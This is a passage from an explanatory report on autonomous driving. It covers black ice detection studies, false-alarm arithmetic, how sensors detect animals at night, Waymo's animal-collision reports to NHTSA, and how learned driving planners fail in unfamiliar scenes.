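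*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) describes estimating friction in this way with a one-tenth-scale model racing car. The software compared the commanded speed and turning rate with those measured by the car's lidar and motion sensors, and treated a large enough gap as slip. It then estimated μ as the largest acceleration recorded without slip, divided by g.

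The car slipped 148 times in 56 runs, and the software detected every slip, with two false alarms. Its detection times differed from the onset visible on video by an average of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the surface. Part of that difference is uncertainty in reading the video, but a full-size car at 90 km/h travels 10 to 15 m in that time.

Oeltjen and colleagues conclude that their friction estimates were "consistently within 5–10%" of measurements with a force gauge, but their table gives average errors of 6.1% on tile, 11.4% on cardboard and 16.5% on acrylic. All three surfaces had much more grip than ice, with measured values of μ from 0.69 to 1.02. A racing car also has a reason to reach the limit of grip on every lap, but a taxi with passengers should stay well below it and so would rarely obtain such an estimate.

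### Have camera studies tested clear ice?

A neural network may still detect visual differences that people overlook. Maanpää and colleagues drove a research car 1,538 km in Finland, over 37 hours on 18 days. It carried a colour camera, thermal cameras, a lidar and an optical sensor that estimated the road's grip at points along the car's path. Because they knew that path, they could mark each grip reading at the right spot in images taken shortly before, when the spot was up to 50 m ahead. They then trained a network to predict the grip at every pixel.

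Ojala and Seppänen trained a smaller network, SIWNet, on 4,330 images from a car's front camera, taken on 12 days in central and northern Europe. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, which a planner could use when choosing a speed. In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (2024), Ojala and Alamikkotervo used images from 58 fixed roadside cameras in Finland. Their network, WCamNet, adds new layers to a large vision model already trained on general images. They trained the new layers on 48,791 road scenes and kept some of the camera stations for testing.

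All three studies treated readings from optical sensors as the correct grip values, on a scale of roughly 0.09 to 0.82. The two Ojala studies rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1, so the table converts their errors back to the original scale. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

| Study | Position of the camera | Error on the test set |
|---|---|---|
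| Maanpää and colleagues, all sensors | Car | 0.058, and 0.097 to 0.112 on three separate drives |
| Ojala and Seppänen | Car | 0.096 |
| Ojala and Alamikkotervo | Roadside | 0.142 |

The separate drives test the Finnish grip map better than the main test set does. The main test set came from different places but the same days as the training data, so the network could have learned each day's general road conditions. On a separate drive in the dark, through falling snow, its error was 0.097. The grip readings on that drive had a standard deviation of 0.104, so always guessing their average would have been nearly as accurate. However, that guess requires knowing the average beforehand, while the network had to estimate it.

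An error of 0.1 in μ also matters much more on slippery roads. If a car estimates μ as 0.7 when it is 0.8, the braking distance it calculates from 50 km/h is wrong by less than 2 m. If it estimates 0.2 when the true value is 0.1, it calculates 49 m but needs 98 m.

All three studies average their errors over every road condition, so a network could miss most clear ice and still score well. Maanpää and colleagues say most of their data came from dry, wet or snowy roads, and that much of their network's accuracy came from separating dry roads from snowy ones. Suppose one test image in 200 showed clear ice, and a network rated the grip in each of those icy images as 0.75 instead of 0.1. If it made no other mistakes, its overall error would be 0.046, lower than any in the table.

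The labels are also uncertain. Maanpää and colleagues assume their optical sensor's grip estimates are accurate to within 0.1 at best. In the SIWNet data, the sensor measured the road under the bumper, at least 4.6 m from the nearest stretch the network analysed, so a label could easily be wrong at the edge of an icy patch. Some of the roadside cameras were up to 1.5 km from the sensor that supplied their labels.

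Other studies leave the same gap. Ma and colleagues describe a camera system by Tian and others that exceeded 92% accuracy, but it put snow and ice in one category, so most of its success could have come from snow. The figure also excludes scenes with shadows, and ice tends to last longest in shade. In *Tracking the Invisible*, Yang and Bos (2026) combined colour and thermal images to find the wheel tracks of earlier cars on snow-covered roads. Following such tracks can improve traction, but the method doesn't estimate friction, and a bare road with clear ice has no snow to hold tracks.

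Researchers could fill this gap by reporting a separate error for hours when black ice and sleet cover the roads, at night and at several distances. That would be more useful than another overall average. The National Land Survey of Finland, whose research institute built the grip-map car, says the car collects data in those conditions. Keeping the road's actual temperature in the data would also help. Maanpää and colleagues rescaled every thermal image to the same average because their cameras' calibration kept shifting, so the network could not use those images to determine whether the road was above or below freezing.

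### Why most ice alarms would be false

Even a good detector has trouble with something as rare as black ice. Suppose that ice covers one in 10,000 road segments, each 100 m long, and that a detector raises an alarm on 95% of icy segments (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 99% of the others (its specificity).

Of a million road segments, 100 are icy, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 100.

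On these figures, a car at 50 km/h would get a false alarm about every 12 minutes. If it slowed sharply each time, passengers would complain and drivers behind might run into it. A less sensitive detector would give fewer false alarms but would also miss more real ice.

An alarm multiplies the odds of ice by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds after an alarm therefore depend on the odds before it, so information from outside the detector can help a great deal. The table assumes that 5% of segments are below freezing, that a tenth of these have been wet recently, and that ice forms only on that tenth. The chance of ice after a report from another car is a guess.

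| What is known beforehand | Chance of ice before the alarm | Chance of ice after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The surface is below 0 °C | 1 in 500 | 16% |
| The surface is below 0 °C and was recently wet | 1 in 50 | 66% |
| Another car slipped there minutes ago | 1 in 5 | 96% |

This is probably too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms are equally likely everywhere. A detector that confuses ice with water will raise most of its false alarms on wet roads. If it raises false alarms on 10% of cold, wet segments instead of 1%, an alarm there means a 16% chance of ice, not 66%. A detector's false-alarm rate on cold, wet roads is therefore a much better measure of its usefulness than its specificity over a whole year of driving.

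### Forecasts and warnings from other cars

Road forecasters estimate a road's surface temperature from the heat it gains from the sun and the ground and loses to the air and the sky. The method is well established, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) cites a numerical model of road temperature and ice from 1992 and a Canadian forecasting model from 2001. Ojala and Alamikkotervo suggest also feeding temperature, precipitation and humidity data into neural networks that analyse camera images. Forecasts are good at ruling out ice across a region on a mild day, but they are less reliable for a single bridge or a shaded bend.

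Cars that have just used the road can provide the local detail. *Connected fleet reveals invisible black ice hotspots* (CARIAD, 2026) describes a friction map from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, and its Swedish subsidiary NIRA Dynamics. More than two million Volkswagen Group cars measure the slip between tyre and road and send the values to a central platform within seconds. The platform warns other cars heading for the same place. Driving at a steady speed provides little information about grip, and according to Langstrand and Rabi, NIRA's method uses data from moments when a car is accelerating or braking.

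In Germany, the fleet registered about 2.54 million slipperiness alerts between 1 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, compared with 360,116 in the same two months a year earlier. CARIAD attributes the sevenfold increase to a harsh winter, but these are raw counts, so growth in the number of connected cars may account for some of the increase.

In the Berlin districts of Marzahn-Hellersdorf and Lichtenberg, the cars recorded more than 30 warnings per 100,000 km, or about one every 3,300 km. In Spandau, on the other side of the city, they recorded fewer than 10 per 100,000 km. If the roads are divided into 100 m segments, even the higher rate is only about one warning per 33,000 segments, and that winter was unusually icy. These rates suggest that one in 10,000 is a reasonable figure for the example, although they don't directly measure how common black ice is. Many icy segments must have produced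 no warning because the cars crossed them gently, and some warnings were presumably due to snow.

Knowing the district raises the odds of ice only about threefold, so nearly all of the detector's alarms would still be false. A warning from the same 100 m of road a few minutes earlier raises the odds far more. CARIAD says its system often detects slippery patches before they appear in weather apps, but it publishes no accuracy figures with that claim.

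Langstrand and Rabi tried to improve such estimates by combining data from many cars. In their simulations, each car that passed through a bend reported how far its motion differed from what its steering should have produced, and a roadside unit took the median of the resulting friction estimates. With at least 50 recent cars, the worst error was about 10%. A quiet road at night won't have that many. The method also works only on bends. Langstrand and Rabi acknowledge that this excludes straight bridges, which are among the most likely places for ice.

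The first car to reach a new patch of black ice gets no warning from any fleet. Fleet data can only give it a better idea of where ice formed on similar nights.

### What Waymo has published

In an October 2025 post, Waymo says its cars can tell ice from snow and slush, but it gives no error rates. It also says the cars use what they "feel" as well as what they see, draw inferences from other road users, and share weather data with the rest of the fleet in the city. The base-rate arithmetic supports combining evidence in this way, and Waymo, with three kinds of sensor and a large fleet, is better placed than most companies to attempt it.

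Waymo also reports driving tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra, and testing on closed courses where cars lose traction on ice. The snowy miles help cars learn to drive in snow but may include very little clear ice on an otherwise bare road.

A convincing test would need only about 300 patches of clear ice. If a system detects them all, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of patches like those, by the same formula that gives the mileage needed to prove a low death rate. Meeting 300 patches on ordinary roads with one icy segment in 10,000 would take about 300,000 km, but a company can make black ice on a test track with a water tanker on a cold night. The company would need to count only detections that came early enough for the car to slow down, and to run the same test on wet asphalt at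 1 °C to measure the rate of false alarms.

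## Why are animals at night hard to detect and predict?

A deer is much easier to detect than a film of ice. It stands about a metre tall and is usually warmer than its surroundings, and almost any sensor on a car will register it at close range. But on a fast country road, the car has to detect the deer from farther away to avoid it, and it also has to predict where the deer will go. Either step can fail on its own. A car may track a deer on the verge for three seconds without error and then hit it because the software predicted that it would stay put. Even an excellent model of deer behaviour is no use if the sensors pick up the deer only 20 m ahead.

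### How far ahead must the car notice a deer?

A car travelling at 90 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7, slightly less grip than good dry asphalt, needs 45.5 m to brake to a stop. If the automated system takes 0.5 seconds to respond, the total stopping distance is about 58 m. A driver who isn't expecting anything may well need 1.5 seconds, which increases the total to about 83 m. If that driver first sees a deer 58 m away, the car is still travelling at about 67 km/h when it reaches the animal.

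Low-beam headlights don't reach 83 m because they point slightly downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. In Europe the angle is typically about 1%, so lamps 65 cm above the road light its surface out to about 65 m. The upper edge of the beam sinks with distance and is only 25 cm above the road at 40 m, where it lights a deer's lower legs and leaves the body in much weaker light. The edge is higher on the kerb side, so a deer coming from the other side is harder to see. To stop within 65 m, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must stay below 77 km/h, while a self-driving car that takes 0.5 seconds could travel at 96 km/h. High beams reach much further, but they dazzle oncoming drivers.

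A full second probably overstates the computer's advantage, at least over an alert driver. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) describes a Waymo car that braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both braked equally hard, with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7, the Waymo car responded only about 0.3 seconds sooner than the modeled driver would have. A tired driver on an unlit road would presumably do worse than the modeled driver, but we can't tell from this case by how much.

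### What cameras, lidar and radar receive in the dark

A camera pixel measures light by collecting photons, and the number it collects varies at random. If the average is N, the typical variation is √N. Suppose that during one exposure a deer's flank sends 100 photons to each pixel and the grass behind it sends 80. The difference is 20, but the random variation in that difference is about 13, so a single pixel can barely distinguish the deer from the grass. At half the distance, the headlights illuminate both four times as brightly, so the difference rises to 80 while the variation rises only to about 27.

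Software can reduce noise a lot by averaging over all the pixels that the deer covers, but a deer twice as far away also covers a quarter as many pixels. Together, the two effects make the signal-to-noise ratio for the whole animal fall with the square of distance. A longer exposure collects more light but adds blur, since a deer running at 10 m/s moves 33 cm in a thirtieth of a second. Deer and cats are easier to detect when they look towards the car, because a reflective layer behind the retina sends the headlight beams back as two bright spots.

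A camera-based system also has to estimate how far away the animal is. Such systems often use the point where an object meets the road, which gives the wrong distance when an animal is in mid-leap. Seen from a camera 1.5 m above the road, a kangaroo 40 m away with its feet 0.5 m in the air lines up with a point on the road 60 m away, so it seems to jump 20 m closer when it lands. A second camera, or a network that has learned how large kangaroos are, can correct this error if the image is reasonably clear.

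Lidar avoids both problems because it supplies its own light and measures distance directly. Its weakness is that it takes far fewer samples. If neighbouring pulses are an angle θ apart (in radians), a target of area A at distance R receives roughly

n = A/(Rθ)²

pulses in each scan. The table assumes a spacing of 0.2° in both directions, which is only an example, since sensors vary widely.

| Target | Area facing the lidar | Pulses at 25 m | Pulses at 50 m | Pulses at 100 m |
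|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.11 m² | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Deer's body, side on | 0.6 m² | 79 | 20 | 5 |
| Adult on foot | 0.85 m² | 112 | 28 | 7 |
| Rear of a car | 2.7 m² | 355 | 89 | 22 |

At 58 m, where the car has to begin responding, about 15 pulses hit the deer and about three hit the cat. Fifteen pulses are enough to show that something is there but perhaps not enough to show what it is.

Dark fur also weakens the returns. A lidar's maximum range varies with the square root of a surface's reflectivity, because the returning light weakens with the square of distance. If a lidar can detect a surface with 80% reflectivity at 250 m, it can detect one with 10% reflectivity at only 88 m. That is still enough to stop from 90 km/h, and dark fur generally reflects more near-infrared light than its colour suggests, so for a deer-sized animal the small number of pulses is probably the greater difficulty.

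Radar works equally well by day and night, but its echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, because the waves spread out on the way there and again on the way back. If an animal reflects a hundredth as much power as a car, the radar can detect it only up to about a third as far away. Radar separates moving objects from the background mainly by their speed towards or away from the sensor. A deer crossing at right angles to the road has almost no speed in that direction, so once the software has allowed for the car's own motion, the deer's body looks much like a stationary object, such as a fence post.

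On an unlit road, a system that relies on cameras alone is at a considerable disadvantage because it has to recognise the deer, or at least its shape, in a dim image and then estimate the distance. However, cameras capture more detail than lidar. With pixels 0.03° apart, a camera takes more than 40 samples for every lidar pulse in the example, so under street lighting it may well identify a cat that the lidar registers only as a few points. Using both sensors is better than using either alone, particularly for detecting small animals.

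### What thermal cameras add

A thermal camera needs no light, because it forms an image from the infrared radiation that every object gives off. The total radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. If a deer's coat is at 15 °C and the road is at 0 °C, the coat gives off about 24% more radiation per square metre than the road. The deer is harder to distinguish on a summer evening. With the coat at 32 °C and the asphalt still at 30 °C, the difference is under 3%.

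Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, state that thermal sensing outperforms both human vision and ordinary cameras at night and in fog. Some of them work for Lynred, a French maker of infrared sensors, but the claim about darkness is hardly controversial. They have published 4,000 pairs of thermal and colour images from city, country and mountain roads around Grenoble, but the result they emphasise is about detecting pedestrians rather than animals.

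The most relevant recordings of deer come from a wooded neighbourhood of Mars Hill, North Carolina. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) reports that researchers drove around it at dawn and dusk over four days in April and collected about 40,000 thermal images, some in heavy rain and dense fog. The conditions were favourable because temperatures of 45 to 65 °F (7 to 18 °C) were cool enough for a deer to stand out, and light traffic allowed the researchers to drive fairly slowly. The images are also less varied than you might expect from their number. At ten images a second, they would amount to little more than an hour of video, with the same few deer in frame after frame.

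Training data for detecting animals is often scarce. *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) proposes converting ordinary wildlife photographs into imitation thermal images and training fast detection networks on them. The converted set has 514 images. These can teach a network the outlines of animals, but colour photographs don't record temperature, so the warm areas in the converted images are guesses. Such a network can't be relied on for summer evenings, when the real thermal contrast is weak or even reversed.

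A thermal camera also doesn't measure distance directly, and it can't be mounted behind the windscreen because ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths it uses. It makes the most sense as an addition to lidar, because a dozen lidar returns that coincide with a warm patch are much more likely to come from an animal than from a bush.

### How a car can avoid something it cannot name

A car with lidar can avoid an object without recognising it. The software estimates where the road surface is, discards the laser reflections from it, and groups the rest into clusters. It compares successive scans to work out how each cluster is moving, then gives the planner a volume of space to avoid and the velocity of that volume. This part of the system represents a llama as a solid object about two metres long, so it doesn't matter if the training data contained no llamas. Developers can also train a network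 to estimate occupied space from camera images, but the network needs enough light and has to learn from examples.

Steam, blowing leaves and plastic bags also return pulses, so engineers have to require a cluster to reach some minimum size or number of returns, or to persist over several scans, before the car brakes. Any such rule will exclude some small animals or delay the response to them. No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* argues that the exclusion is deliberate. It cites a 2022 study which found that carmakers had designed their systems to avoid only animals large enough to damage the car or hurt its occupants, such as moose. That may have been true of the systems the study reviewed, but it doesn't fit Waymo's recent cars very well, since the company describes them slowing for a dog or a raccoon in several of its crash reports.

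An animal lying flat is a harder case. Waymo has to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. *Report 30270-9177* describes a crash in San Francisco at 10:12 a.m. in October 2024, in which a Waymo car travelling at 31 mph hit a small dog lying in the road. Another vehicle had apparently struck the dog already. The Waymo car needed about 21 m to stop. If the dog was 50 cm long and 20 cm high, the lidar in the example would have had about 19 returns from it at that distance, so the sensors probably registered something. The software may have classified the dog as harmless debris, or a vehicle ahead may have hidden it until it was too late to stop.

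The best-known case involves a cat called KitKat, who lived at a shop in San Francisco. *Report 30270-12070* (2025) gives Waymo's account. At 11:40 on an October night, one of its cars was stopped at the kerb while passengers got in. The cat came off the pavement and sat partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for it, the cat moved further under the car, and the pedestrian stepped back. The car then pulled away, and its rear right tyre hit the cat, which died.

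Waymo had told reporters that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (The Independent, *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*). This is hard to reconcile with the company's own report, which says the cat was under the car before it left. According to the Los Angeles Times, video shows the cat under the car for several seconds while a woman crouches beside the vehicle.

Darkness probably had little to do with this. The sensors on a car's roof and sides point outwards, so they lose an animal that goes underneath. The software then has to keep track of the fact that a cat went under the car and has not come out, and hold the car until it does. The woman crouching by the wheel was a second clue. Critics said that a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong, and they are probably right. A driver could not have seen the cat from the seat either, but would have seen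 the woman and got out to look.

### Why animals upset prediction

Prediction models learn mostly from vehicles and people, whose movements are constrained in ways that make them easier to predict. A car can't move sideways, and it usually follows a lane. Pedestrians can turn at any moment, but they walk at about 1.5 m/s and tend to look at the traffic before they step out. A deer can stand still for a minute and then reach the speed of city traffic within a few seconds, without first looking for traffic.

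Suppose a deer is standing 5 m from the car's lane and can accelerate at 5 m/s². It reaches the lane in 1.4 seconds, whereas a walking pedestrian would take 3.3 seconds. At 90 km/h the car covers about 35 m in those 1.4 seconds, and it needs 58 m to stop. So if the deer bolts when the car is between 35 and 58 m away, and then halts in the lane, braking cannot prevent the collision. At 60 km/h the corresponding distances are about 24 and 29 m, so slowing by a third cuts the dangerous stretch from 23 m to 5 m. This only works if the car slows before the deer moves, so the system has to treat a motionless animal as a threat.

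Models trained on people don't readily predict that a motionless deer will suddenly run, because a pedestrian who stands still at the roadside for several seconds is usually waiting for the car to pass. The training method can make the prediction worse. Suppose that half the deer in the recordings ran 10 m across the road and the other half ran 10 m back into the trees. A model that predicts a single position and is trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which is that the deer stays where it is, even though every deer in the recordings ran.

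Most current prediction models avoid this mistake by producing several possible paths, each with a probability. But they learn the probabilities from recordings too, so a model trained on few recordings of deer will give a deer's possible paths roughly the probabilities it learned for pedestrians, or for a general category of other moving things.

Animals that freeze or turn back cause the opposite problem. A deer crossing at 8 m/s clears a lane 3.5 m wide in less than half a second, so a planner that assumes it will keep moving the same way will calculate that the car can safely pass behind it. If the deer stops in the headlights or doubles back, it will be in the car's path. Deer also tend to travel in groups, and a second one may follow after the road looks clear. A driver who grew up in the country knows to wait, and a model could learn this too, but only from scenes that include the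 second deer.

A simple alternative to predicting the animal's path is for the system to calculate everywhere the animal could be within the next two seconds and choose a speed at which none of those places is dangerous. On a rural road at night this causes little delay, since animals at the roadside are uncommon. In a city, the car would have to slow for every dog on a pavement unless the system could tell a dog on a short lead from a loose one. Neither path prediction nor this calculation determines whether the car should brake, swerve or strike an animal already in its path. The planner makes that decision.

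### How many animals have Waymo's cars hit?

By late 2025, the figure usually cited was at least 14 collisions since mid-2021, in which five animals died. The Independent traces it to the San Francisco Chronicle, which took it from NHTSA's crash data. No Kill Advocacy Center used the figure in its campaign for a law to protect small animals.

The individual reports in those data broadly support the count. Thirteen of them, including one from Transdev, a contractor that supplied test drivers, describe Waymo cars hitting animals between April 2022 and November 2025. At least four of the animals died. In release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) identifies another animal collision, number 30270-8612, which brings the total to 14. The exact match may be a coincidence. The 13 include *Report 30270-13270*, on a domestic animal hit in San Francisco at 8:17 p.m. in November 2025, which appears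 to be the dog in The Independent's article. Newspapers were printing the total within days of that accident, probably before NHTSA had released the report, so their count probably left it out. The true number was therefore probably a little above 14, and at least four more collisions followed in the first half of 2026.

Eleven of the 17 collisions whose reports give the hour happened in the dark (the count excludes number 30270-8612, whose report doesn't). This doesn't show that Waymo's cars detect animals poorly at night, because cats, raccoons and deer are more active then, and the proportion also depends on how many miles the cars drove at each hour.

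Comparison with human drivers is harder still because, as The Independent notes, data on animals they hit are scarce. It cites an estimate, from an article published by Indiana University, that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if the estimate is for the United States, the rate is 1.7 cats per million miles. Subtracting 50 million miles a quarter from Waymo's mid-2026 total gives roughly 150 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of November 2025. At the human rate, its cars would have hit about 250 cats over that distance, while the reports contain 14 animals of all kinds.

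These figures don't show that Waymo is 18 times better at avoiding animals. Estimates of cats hit by cars have to allow for the many unreported cases, while Waymo's figure contains only reported ones. Waymo may not know of every collision, because hitting a small animal can barely slow the car. It judged that three such crashes had changed its cars' speed by less than 1 mph, according to the same release notes, and a bump that slight is easy to mistake for a pothole. Waymo also drives mainly in cities, which have many cats but few deer, while the figure for human drivers covers every kind of road.

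The reporting rules also changed. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, since 16 June 2025 companies have had to report a less severe crash only if property damage passes a threshold. This has affected which animals appear in the data. Of the eight reports here from after the change, six involve pets. The other two involve wild animals, a raccoon and a deer, and in both cases the car was damaged badly enough to need towing. If a Waymo car now kills an opossum without being damaged, the collision may not appear in the data. NHTSA also does not collect mileage under the order. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) says that the data may be incomplete or unverified, and that some crashes have more than one report.

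### Which collisions could a driver have avoided?

The reports are more useful as individual cases than for estimating a rate. In five of them, an animal came out from behind or between other vehicles: *Report 30270-15403* (2026), *Report 30270-11698*, *Report 30270-10957*, *Report 30270-9822* and *Report 30270-11840*. The last column of the table shows the distance a car needs to stop from the reported speed, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds and a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7.

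| Report | What happened | Time and place | Speed | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *30270-15403* | Dog came from between two parked cars | 11:18 p.m., San Francisco | 16 mph (26 km/h) | 7 m |
| *30270-11698* | Pet came from in front of a parked vehicle | 2:45 a.m., Austin | 16 mph (26 km/h) | 7 m |
| *30270-10957* | Pet came from in front of a parked vehicle | 9:14 a.m., Phoenix | 20 mph (32 km/h) | 10 m |
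| *30270-9822* | Pet came through a gap in queuing traffic | 4:53 p.m., Tempe | 21 mph (34 km/h) | 11 m |
| *30270-11840* | Apparent cat came from behind a parked vehicle | 11:34 p.m., Austin | 26 mph (42 km/h) | 16 m |

A cat running at 5 m/s covers the metre between a parked car and the path of a passing one in a fifth of a second. Even at 16 mph, the Waymo car would have travelled only 1.4 m in that time, which is too short a distance for a person or a computer to stop. Driving more slowly past parked cars would have helped, and 26 mph may have been too fast for a street that Waymo itself describes as narrow, though many human drivers would have gone at least as fast. In San Francisco, the car had begun to brake and steer left when the dog ran into its front right side, and the dog's lead ended up under the tyre.

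In *Report 30270-8120*, an animal that looked like a cat ran out in Phoenix at 4:37 a.m. and hit the left side of a self-driving car, near the rear. Most of the car had already passed, so earlier detection would have helped only if the car had also predicted that the animal would run out and slowed well in advance.

Some of the collisions happened with a trained person in the driver's seat. In May 2024, a test driver on a San Francisco highway took over from the system shortly before the car hit a raccoon at 61 mph (*Report 30531-7966*). A year earlier in the same city, a car travelling at 23 mph with a test driver aboard hit and killed a small dog that ran in front of it (*Report 30270-5762*). These cases are weak evidence that a human would not have done better, because a person supervising a computer has to notice the animal, decide that the system isn't going to respond and then take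 over, which is slower than just braking.

Waymo's *Report 30270-3010* (2022) describes a collision in Phoenix that year. A cat stepped off the kerb at 11:30 p.m., and the car hit it at 24 mph. The report mentions braking only after it describes the impact, though it may not list events in order. If it does, the car either failed to detect a cat in the open or did not have time to act.

KitKat's death was avoidable because the car was stationary and only had to wait. A driver could probably also have avoided the dog lying in the San Francisco street, unless the vehicle ahead hid it.

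The two fast collisions of 2026 most resemble a collision with a deer on a country road. In January, a raccoon ran from the left onto a highway in Del Valle, Texas, at 3:02 a.m. The car was traveling at 49 mph and needed about 46 m to stop. Waymo says in *Report 30270-13663* (2026) that the car slowed to yield before hitting the raccoon, so it had detected the animal in the dark at highway speed.

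At 1:03 a.m. in May, in Burlingame, California, a deer ran out from the right and collided with a Waymo car that had nobody at the wheel. *Report 30270-15249* (2026) gives the car's speed as 48 mph. No one reported an injury. If the deer ran 5 m at 10 m/s to reach the lane, the car had half a second to react and covered about 11 m in that time. It needed 44 m to stop, so in that case no driver could have prevented the collision. If the deer had been standing in view on the verge beforehand, a careful driver would already have slowed down. Waymo does not mention any braking or say when the car first detected the deer.

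## What does a learned planner do when a scene is unlike its training data?

A deer frozen in the headlights is familiar to many rural drivers, but a neural network's training data may include only a handful of examples, or none. This kind of difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used is called distribution shift. Other examples include snow-covered road signs and a new city. The network still produces an output in these situations, but that output may not indicate that the scene was unusual.

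### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A network that classifies road surfaces gives each class k a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a network classifies road surfaces as dry asphalt, wet asphalt or snow, and gives an image of black ice scores of 1, 6 and 0. The probability of wet asphalt is then 99%. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the network cannot output "none of these". The 99% only means that the image resembles wet asphalt far more than it resembles the other two.

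A strange input can even raise the network's confidence. The scores are roughly weighted sums of the features the network detects in the image, so if those features are twice as strong as usual, the scores double and the network's probability for wet asphalt rises above 99.99%.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, tested whether two networks became less certain in bad weather. Both had learned to label street scenes from images without bad weather, and both estimated their own uncertainty at every pixel. To be a useful warning, the average uncertainty of an image should nearly always be higher for fog, rain, snow or night than for ordinary conditions. It was higher only 30% of the time for one network and 45% for the other, which is worse than chance. Part of the reason is that the estimates were meant for finding small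 unknown objects, and averaging them over a whole image discards most of the information.

### What counts as a corner case?

Koopman's definition of an edge case depends on what the training data contain, and Schmidt and colleagues put the same idea into mathematics. Let P be the distribution of the training data. A new sensor reading x, whose correct label is y, is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

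By this definition, snow stops being a corner case once the training data include enough of it. An earlier classification, based on examples, listed traffic jams as anomalies, although BMW and Daimler sell self-driving systems that work only in traffic jams.

Schmidt and colleagues distinguish two types of corner case. In a semantic corner case, something unknown, such as a llama, appears in part of an otherwise ordinary image. In a co-variate corner case, all the objects are of familiar types but the whole image looks different, as it does in fog.

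A known object in an unusual situation, such as a van parked across both lanes, is harder to classify as a corner case. It isn't one for perception if the network recognises vans wherever they are, but if the network has learned to use position as a clue, the van may be as hard to recognise as an unknown object. Even with perfect recognition, the planner may have no training examples of what to do next.

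Black ice fits neither type well. The training data may contain plenty of images that look like a wet road and plenty of rough, white ice labelled "ice", but no wet-looking images labelled "ice". The car receives only the image, not the label, so a system that checks whether the image is familiar will not flag it.

### Familiar behaviour in unfamiliar scenes

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one included something absent from the models' training data, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. These changes reduced the models' success rates by an average of 22.8%.

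The four strongest models performed fairly well in unfamiliar scenes that called for a familiar response. Their scores, which combine driving quality with success rate, fell by only 7% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. The scores fell by 54% when the scene required an unfamiliar action, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following pedestrians who were walking in the lane. The models typically kept following the lane instead. One of them, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed.

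When the road was fully blocked, PlanT 2.0's score fell by more than any other model's. Better sensors would not have helped, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. The planner had learned to associate traffic cones with changing lanes. When the researchers removed the cones from a roadworks scene, its score fell from 100 to 0, although the large warning sign was still there. Similarly, two other models were more likely to react to deer and zebras, whose legs they mistook for a pedestrian's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

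These research models were tested in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to real roads. A commercial car with a separate check for solid objects ahead would presumably stop for a blocked road. But TransFuser++ had lidar and still drove into a wall with a picture of a road printed on it. A planner can learn to ignore a sensor if it rarely needs that sensor in training.

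*MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) reports a similar result with real recordings. Waymo has published about 4,000 clips of unusual events, which it says occur with a frequency of less than 0.003% in daily driving. When Keskar and colleagues replaced the camera images with blank ones, the average distance between their planner's path and the recorded path hardly changed, so the planner must have been relying mostly on the car's recent motion and the intended direction. They attribute this to how their design combined images with motion, so the result is weak evidence about other planners. It does show that this average distance is a poor test of whether a planner responds to the scene.

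### How small errors accumulate

*Sequence of Expert* (2025) calls imitation learning the industry's mainstream approach. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound, as Guan and colleagues describe. If a car at 90 km/h points 1° away from its lane's direction, it drifts sideways by 44 cm every second. After two seconds, a car 1.8 m wide has reached the edge of a lane 3.5 m wide. Careful drivers rarely let this happen, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to steer back.

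Suppose that the network gives T commands, and that each has a small chance ε of being wrong as long as the car is in a familiar position. If the network recovers from every mistake at once, the expected number of wrong commands is εT. If the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that all later commands are wrong too, the expected number is about

εT²/2

A network that issues ten commands a second issues 600 in a minute. If each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an error, the expected number of wrong commands in that minute is 0.06 if the network recovers immediately and 18 if it never recovers. Real networks fall somewhere in between. For this reason, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a low error on recorded data as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network can drive.

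The standard remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. Developers let the network drive, ask an expert for the right action in the situations it encounters, add those examples to the training data and train it again. Letting an imperfect network drive on a real road is dangerous, so developers often use a simulator, where the expert can be another program.

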